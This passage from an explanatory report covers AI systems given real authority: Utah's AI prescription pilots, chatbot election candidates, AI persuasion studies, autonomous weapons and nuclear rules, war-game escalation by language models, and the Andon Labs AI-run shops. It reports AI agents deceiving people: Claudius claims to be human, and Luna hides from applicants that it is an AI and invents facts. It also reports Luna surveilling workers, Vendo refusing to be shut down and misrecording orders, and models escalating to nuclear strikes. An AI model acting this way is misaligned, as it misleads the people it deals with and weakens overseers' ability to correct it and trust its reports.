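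Utah got around this with its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which created a state office that can make temporary agreements with companies that want to test AI. The state relaxes particular rules for a particular product, on conditions it negotiates with the company. As passed, the act let an agreement last a year, with one possible extension. For this company and this use, the state stops enforcing the rule that would have made the prescription invalid, but the AI doesn't become a doctor or acquire any rights.

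Utah's first agreement on AI prescriptions, announced in January 2026, allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The list excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention disorders, and doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. With a renewal, a human doctor has already examined and diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, so the AI decides only whether anything has changed that should stop the renewal.

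The pilot that began on 5 October 2026 goes further, because the AI issues the first prescription. Patients with acne can get one from a system made by Nolla Health without a doctor's visit, which the company calls a first in the United States. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the limits. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, meaning ones that patients put on their skin. This rules out oral isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Supervision then loosens in stages:

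| Patients | What the physician does | Who in effect decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | The physician |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards | The AI, subject to correction |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | The AI, in most cases with no review |

For the first 100 patients, the AI drafts prescriptions, and a doctor who disagrees can stop them. From patient 101 on, a pharmacist can dispense the treatment before any doctor has looked at the case, so the AI's output itself changes what the pharmacist may do. This is a small but real official power. Nothing Diella has produced is known to have had an effect of that kind.

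The first two stages can't rule out rare serious mistakes. If doctors found none in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures come from a rule of thumb that puts the upper limit, with 95% confidence, at 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. A limit of 0.6% seems reasonable for acne creams, where a typical mistake means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, but it would be far too high for insulin or blood thinners. The pilot's safety therefore depends a good deal on its short list of drugs, and a good record with acne would be weak grounds for lengthening that list.

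Utah can take the power back by ending the agreement or letting it expire, after which the ordinary licensing rules apply again and pharmacists must refuse the AI's prescriptions. Doing so now would cause little disruption, since people with acne could go back to seeing doctors. The renewal pilot could become harder to end, like the hospitals' purchasing agent, if thousands of people came to rely on it for blood pressure tablets and clinics stopped keeping appointments free for renewals.

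Utah's agreement also can't waive federal law. The federal statute on medicines requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law", and it is debatable whether an AI operating under a state waiver counts as one. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025, would have settled the question by letting an AI qualify as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the federal drug regulator had approved it.

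### AI candidates for election

Ministers and prescribers are given their authority from above, but several people have tried to win authority for an AI from voters. Kayser-Bril traces the idea to at least 2017 and calls the record "a chronology of failure". In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI guide policy. He lost, with about 4,000 votes.

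Two attempts to get a chatbot elected in 2024 did worse. In Britain's general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as the human behind "AI Steve", a chatbot that talked to residents and collected their views on policy. He came last with 179 votes. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor and promised to govern by the decisions of a chatbot he called VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a person entitled to vote could hold the office. Miller appeared on the ballot under his own name and received 327 votes in the primary, about 3% of the total. During the race, OpenAI, whose model VIC used, cut off access to the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. This showed that a supplier could remove a chatbot candidate, although Miller said he could move VIC to another company's model.

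In 2025 a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI would lead it, with a doctoral student, Koki Okumura, as the human in charge. The party had no members of parliament, having failed to win any seats, and its founder had left. A party can arrange its internal affairs this way without an election official's approval.

In each of these elections the legal candidate was a human, and the AI's role depended on that person's promise to follow it. If Miller had won, he could have stopped consulting VIC at any time, and nobody could have made him start again. But a mayor who keeps such a promise and signs whatever a chatbot recommends gives it the practical power of the office. Election law, which governs who may stand, does little to restrict whose advice the winner follows. This hasn't happened so far mostly because hardly anyone votes for such candidates.

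### Influence without office

An AI system might also affect politics by changing voters' minds. The largest test so far is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments covered 707 political issues and included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom discussed an issue with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

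Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, depending on the model. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. Those are large effects for political persuasion. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the original conversations remained. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

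*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects in a real election. About 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by closer to 10 points. Americans probably had firmer opinions of two very famous candidates.

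These results are evidence against the view that AI can't change anyone's politics, but they don't transfer directly to an election. The participants had agreed to take part and had nothing to lose by moving a slider. A voter at home can close the chat, and the opposing side can use a chatbot too. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism that persuasion studies involve low stakes also applies here, though less strongly, because individual voters have little at stake in their own vote.

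Persuading people is also different from having political power. The researchers chose the issue, the side and the audience, and the same model would have argued the opposite case if they had told it to. The influence was therefore theirs, just as the influence of a leaflet belongs to the campaign that issued it. Evidence that the influence was the AI's own would be a system that picked a political aim without instructions, kept to it when its operator wanted something else, and used its conversations to advance it. The experiments didn't test for any of these. A popular chatbot might also lean one way because of an accident of training, and slightly shift the views of millions of people in a direction that nobody chose. It would be hard to call that the AI's political agency, but no human would be directing it either.

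### Personhood and responsibility

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He believes many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing.

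If Diella were a legal person and a minister, Rama could blame it for a corrupt tender, and the public could only demand the chatbot's resignation. He does not have that excuse, because the decree makes the prime minister responsible and the court found no one else to hold responsible. Utah did not make its AI prescriber a legal person either. It made its agreement with a company, which has assets and can lose its permission.

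*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* offers a reply by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A legislature could give an AI system the duty to pay compensation, and assets to pay it from, without giving it a vote or a right to exist. If the system's owner had died or couldn't be found, an injured person could then sue the system itself. This argument is reasonable for ownerless systems, and some proposals for AI-managed companies rely on it, but it is much weaker where the owner is easy to find, as Rama and Nolla Health are. Making the system a separate legal person would then mainly help the owner, who could leave it with too little money to pay.

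## Military command: autonomous weapons, nuclear decisions and the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute

Militaries have used weapons that trigger themselves for more than a century. A sea mine explodes when a ship comes near, without a person choosing the ship, but nobody would say the mine commands anything. Newer weapons can search an area, tell a tank from a lorry and attack the tank. How much military power such a weapon has depends on which decisions its software makes and which a person made before launch.

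### What an autonomous weapon decides

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that chases an aircraft chosen by the pilot who fired it is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. Navies have used autonomous weapons since about 1980, in the form of ship guns that fire by themselves at any incoming missile their radar detects.

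The Department of Defense requires both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association, which advocates limits on weapons, pointed out in 2023. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. It described judgment as involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not include manual control. A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic during a missile attack has exercised judgment in this sense, even without approving each shot.

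The directive doesn't ban any weapon either, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the 2023 revision came out, according to Breaking Defense. Instead, it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The weapon must perform reliably in realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to the Department of Defense's summary.

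Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon. Officials can also waive a review. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons, and it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes.

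An autonomous weapon has military power of a narrow kind. Its operator delegates that power at launch and may then be unable to take it back. This is weak evidence of independent control, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the power lasts only until the weapon explodes or runs out of fuel. A system that could keep launching weapons would be more worrying.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

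President Donald Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or changed the phrase about human judgment, which the 2023 revision had left unchanged. According to CNAS (2023), another think tank, changing the phrase then would have been very significant because the United States had made it a centrepiece of its position at the UN.

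Specialists also disagree about the definitions. The CSIS paper proposes treating the "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. The broader definition has a practical advantage if one program picks targets for a thousand simple drones. The drones may all count as semi-autonomous, so a review of each drone would miss the program choosing the targets.

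The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" through whom authority passes. An AI system is not an individual, so it can't be part of that chain, though it could advise everyone in it.

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command fits this definition despite its name. A four-star general or admiral will lead the headquarters, which will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the headquarters to begin operating by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new command of this type, although the officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing authority in the meantime.

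Congress may also turn parts of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record how each system selected its targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

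### Automated final guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why a right to intervene may be hard to keep. At first, pilots steered most of the small attack drones there by radio while watching video from the drone. Jammers near the front cut the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the drone is flying low. Developers therefore added automated guidance for the final approach. The pilot locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks the vehicle's image and steers the drone into it even if the link fails.

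Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Wartime figures are hard to check, but even half that effect would explain why armies want the software.

A drone of this kind is semi-autonomous under the US directive because the pilot chose the vehicle. If the link fails, a semi-autonomous weapon must not attack anything an operator has not selected. Software could take over more of the decision, as the table shows.

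| System | What people choose | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with automated final guidance | The particular vehicle to attack | The path for the last few hundred metres |
| Drone that hunts within a set area | The area, the time limit and the kind of target | Which vehicle to attack, and when |
| Program that directs many drones along a front | The aim of the operation and its rules | Which targets matter most, and which drones to send |

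The hunting drone makes a lethal choice, and if it mistakes a school bus for an army lorry, the passengers die although no person chose to attack them. But it can't decide to move to another area, call in artillery or keep fighting after a ceasefire. Command includes such decisions, along with the authority to give orders that soldiers must obey. The program in the last row would come much closer to command. If its orders took effect without approval, it would be directing forces even if every document named a colonel as the commander.

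Who could withdraw that power, and what they would risk by doing so, would then depend on the colonel's staff. If they still knew where the drones were and how to assign them, they could switch the program off and carry on more slowly; otherwise, switching it off in the middle of an attack might lose the battle. They would then face the same problem as the hospitals with their purchasing agent, but with much less time to solve it.

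### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons, such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement, and its mandate ran to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The talks have not produced a binding treaty. They work by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support.

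Support for rules is still broad. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further consultations, and three voted against. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group in a joint statement that its draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups are asking for regulation or a ban.

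Part of the difficulty is deciding what people must control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the official wordings. Britain refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context, and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. A government could accept any of these phrases and still let a drone choose a vehicle within a set area. A rule that a person must approve every target would in theory be easier to check, but it would also cover defensive guns that navies have used for decades.

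### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise that people will decide on nuclear war. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The US-China statement is one sentence long, is not legally binding and has no means of verification. But it was also easy to make, because leaders have little wish to give up this power.

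The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which went into service in 1985, could launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the launch decision to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

American law has so far dealt with AI in nuclear decisions in general terms. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A framework issued alongside Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security went further and forbade agencies to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out those decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum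 "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. The public text of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

The Senate committee's draft would put a firmer rule into statute, prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the draft doesn't include a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. That leaves a large gap, because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI systems detect the missiles, judge the enemy's intentions and draw up the options, the president has little except their output on which to base the decision.

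### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons, so researchers study what models choose in games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

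On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning limited nuclear strikes during a war. In 76% at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys a country. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the game's accident simulation raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly.

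GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, where defeat on the last turn would be final. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught the model restraint that a desperate enough situation could override, though he can't confirm this from outside the company. If he is right, a defence ministry that tested the model only in crises without a deadline would have been badly misled about how it behaves under pressure.

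The 95% figure may overstate the rate of nuclear use. It appears to count every action at or above a certain point on the game's escalation scale, and some of those actions are threats or warnings. In one game Claude chose a strategic threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use", but the scale ranks that threat higher than a tactical strike.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and territory decided who won. Some scenarios included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios cover only a few kinds of crisis and that newer models may behave differently. He also can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

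No humans played the same game, so its results can't show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders. Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no great-power crisis has led to nuclear use, but leaders in a real crisis fear for their own cities, and players in a game don't have to. Human players have also used nuclear weapons in games, as in Proud Prophet, a large American war game held in 1983. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues offers a better comparison because it gave a US-China crisis to both language models and national security experts. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

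These results are a good reason not to delegate command to the models tested, but they aren't evidence that any model has command or is trying to get it. The models "ordered" nuclear strikes because Payne's program had them choose from a list, and it could have given them an unrelated task instead. A simulation also can't show whether a government would hand over real forces, whether officers would carry out a machine's orders or how quickly somebody would step in. It is more relevant to the use of models as advisers, because a president's staff might well ask a model what to do, and the answer could depend on a detail as minor as whether the question mentioned a deadline.

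### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public dispute so far about military control of an AI model was between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It did not involve an AI system rebelling against people.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that its suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Arms Control Association, the company rejected contract changes that would have removed existing safeguards on both. The government refused any restrictions. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so the word "lawful" did little to limit them, and Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the law set.

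At this stage Anthropic could set the terms on which it supplied Claude, and the Pentagon could refuse them and buy a different model. Then, in February and March, the government used a power that an ordinary customer doesn't have, taking what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

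Trump's June memorandum set general policy on the issues in the dispute. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations links this clause directly to the dispute. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for "mission-critical applications", which implies that dropping a supplier could leave the military without something it needs.

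In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Because the designations are separate, Anthropic could win one case and remain excluded under the other.

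On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Claude held no power at any of these steps. It had no say in the contract and no standing in court, and either Anthropic or the Pentagon could have ended its military work without consulting it. Anthropic had power over the model through training and the terms on which it supplied it. The government could put pressure on Anthropic through contracts and designations, and judges could limit the government's power to do so.

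The appeals court's concern about influence is reasonable, though, and it applies to more than an off switch. Whoever trains a model shapes what it will refuse or recommend, and the customer may not notice until an unusual situation comes up. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games would be an example if it came from training. A company could lose all access to a model on military computers and still affect its answers for years. Some of those effects might be accidental, chosen by neither the company nor the state.

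The new policy leaves fewer people able to stop a dangerous system. An army can't sensibly rely on software that a supplier might disable during a battle. But if the supplier can't disable it, only the government can, and the government may be the least likely to object to its own uses of the software.

### Pressures on the human role

Speed and jamming mainly threaten human control in the last moments of an attack. A ship's crew may detect a missile only a minute or two before it hits, and jamming can cut the radio link a pilot needs to correct a drone's course. In both cases the military gains a lot by letting software take over. A requirement that operators can always intervene, like the one in the Senate draft, will be hard to apply to a weapon designed to keep working when nobody can communicate with it.

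Large numbers of drones cause a different problem, which is that people who are able to judge each target may not have time to do so. If one officer supervises 200 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, the officer has three seconds for each proposal. Nobody could check for civilians in that time, so the officer's approval would mean very little. The Pentagon wants its new command to build "scalable" unmanned forces, and if the number of drones grows faster than the number of trained supervisors, those supervisors will end up in a similar position.

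People also defer to machines when they have more time than that. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. A person approved the launch, so a rule requiring human approval for each strike would not have saved the Tornado.

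Officers have personal reasons to keep control, however. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take feasible precautions, and only a person can be punished for failing to do so. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates. This second rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander was reckless to launch the weapon at all, which would be difficult if it had passed its official review.

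Distrust is probably the stronger protection for now. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he didn't trust the system and partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than five missiles. But this distrust fades as a system builds a good record, even if the system hasn't yet met the situation in which it will fail.

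Testing can find some of those situations in advance. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt to them. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

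## A shop run by an AI: Project Vend and Andon Market

Giving an AI system real authority is much safer in a shop than in an army, because the worst likely result is that somebody loses money. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents on real tasks, has let agents run small businesses since 2025. The first was a fridge in an office, and by April 2026 the company had given an agent $100,000 to open a shop on a city street.

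### The first phase of Project Vend

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which its makers called Claudius, had instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging system, but people physically stocked the fridge.

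Claudius lost money, often through simple mistakes. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to about $770, according to Inc. It quoted prices without finding out what the goods cost, so it sold some of them at a loss. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of drinks that normally sells for $15, and it told some customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Customers could also talk it into discounts and free items, The Decoder reports. When an engineer asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, Claudius began taking orders for "specialty metal items" and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. That sale cut its net worth by 17% in one day, according to Futurism's *Bot Business Owner*. Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

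Anthropic blamed most of this on a lack of tools and support. Andon Labs was more critical of the models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents handled small tasks well, but they planned badly over long periods and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One sold store credit at its Happy Hour discount, in effect borrowing from its customers at a very high interest rate.

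### What changed in the second phase

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies kept changing the set-up. They moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave it a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. They also added an agent to design merchandise and another, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive.

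The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same underlying model, so the chief executive had the same weaknesses it was supposed to correct in Claudius. Results also improved because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pestering Claudius for bargains.

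Customers could still cheat Claudius. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock. Claudius and Seymour Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage.

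Throughout the second phase, Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius would have to check with a human before buying anything. Claudius chose the goods and the prices, but it had less power to spend money than a human purchasing agent with a company card.

In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could run the vending business much better. *Fortune* had tested a similar agent, Vendo, by having about 25 of its journalists ask it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before.

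Vendo also refused a journalist's request to terminate itself and hand control to a human. A good shop assistant wouldn't close the business because a customer asked, and Vendo had just rejected a forged letter for much the same reason. Petersson joked about a self-preservation instinct, but the refusal would be stronger evidence of such an instinct if the request had come from Andon Labs, which could in any case stop the software without Vendo's cooperation.

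### Luna and Andon Market

Andon Market opened in April 2026 at 2102 Union Street, in the wealthy Cow Hollow district of San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone.

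Luna filled the shelves with candles, art prints, board games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the danger of machines taking over. It advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered two of them full-time work. It didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' account.

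SFist (2026) reported that Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, didn't think the shop would be lucrative. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop did not make a profit in that time.

### Errors, false statements and surveillance

Luna's first mistake was forgetting to schedule any staff for opening day. It soon bought too many candles, according to Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*. The OECD piece is an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, based on reports by NBC News and others.

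The same entry lists false statements by Luna, including a claim that it had signed the lease. In a phone interview with NBC, Luna explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea. Within minutes it wrote in an email, quoted by Moneywise, "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." It added that it tended to fabricate plausible details under pressure in conversation. Luna also listed tea among the shop's goods in an interview with Sherwood News.

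These errors affect how far Luna's descriptions of its own position can be trusted. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, and Andon Market's website calls the business "AI-owned" and signs a message from "Luna, Owner". Software is not a legal person in California, so Luna can't own the shop or anything in it. The claim is good marketing for a company that sells AI management, and it may have misled some visitors about who was responsible for the business.

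Luna's monitoring of workers is more serious than the tea. Luna can watch the staff on the security cameras, and it changed the staff handbook after noticing an employee using a phone during a quiet period. A human manager might do the same, but people get bored and take breaks, while software can check every minute of footage for the price of running the model. This gives Luna a small but literal power over other people. That power depends entirely on Andon Labs, which gave Luna the cameras and whose authority as employer backs the handbook.

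### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours, and had bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission. The details reported by Stan are less dramatic than the news coverage, which made the firing sound like a machine using a boss's most feared power.

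Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. For months Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training but did not try to end the contract. Eventually people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026) remarks in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the humans seemed to have led Luna to the decision, which seems right. To fill the vacancy, Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview.

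Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He worries more about later models because he thinks companies are increasingly training them to pursue goals ruthlessly. A company could easily remove the human review that Luna's recommendation went through.

### Sales and losses

By September the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, according to an SFGATE reporter's account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Screens in the shop display its sales to the dollar, and the revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. If the balance kept falling at the same average rate, about $8,000 a month, the money would run out in spring 2027, long before the lease ends. It may last longer, because some of the early spending was on setting up the shop.

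In August, Luna was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model it opened with, and there is no report of a change since. Stronger models had come out by then, so the losses are weak evidence of how well the best current systems could run the same shop.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble with a different company's model. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot old orders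 once they no longer fitted into the text the model can take in at once. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

### Who runs the shop

Petersson told *Fortune* that AI agents were running Andon Labs' businesses without any human decision-maker, but the SFGATE reporter wrote that Luna needed people to "rubber stamp" any decision it made. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes disregards Luna's requests to go and look at things in the back room, since nobody would then be watching the shop. Luna also keeps asking him to pick up an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes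 for a loose coaster. He still calls it a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and schedules, most of them without human input, and referring harder questions to "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. The other evidence is roughly consistent with Luna being the decision-maker on routine matters, such as choosing greeting cards, but not on the dismissal, the one high-stakes decision for which a detailed account exists.

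| Matter | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the design and commissioned a mural | The founders signed the lease |
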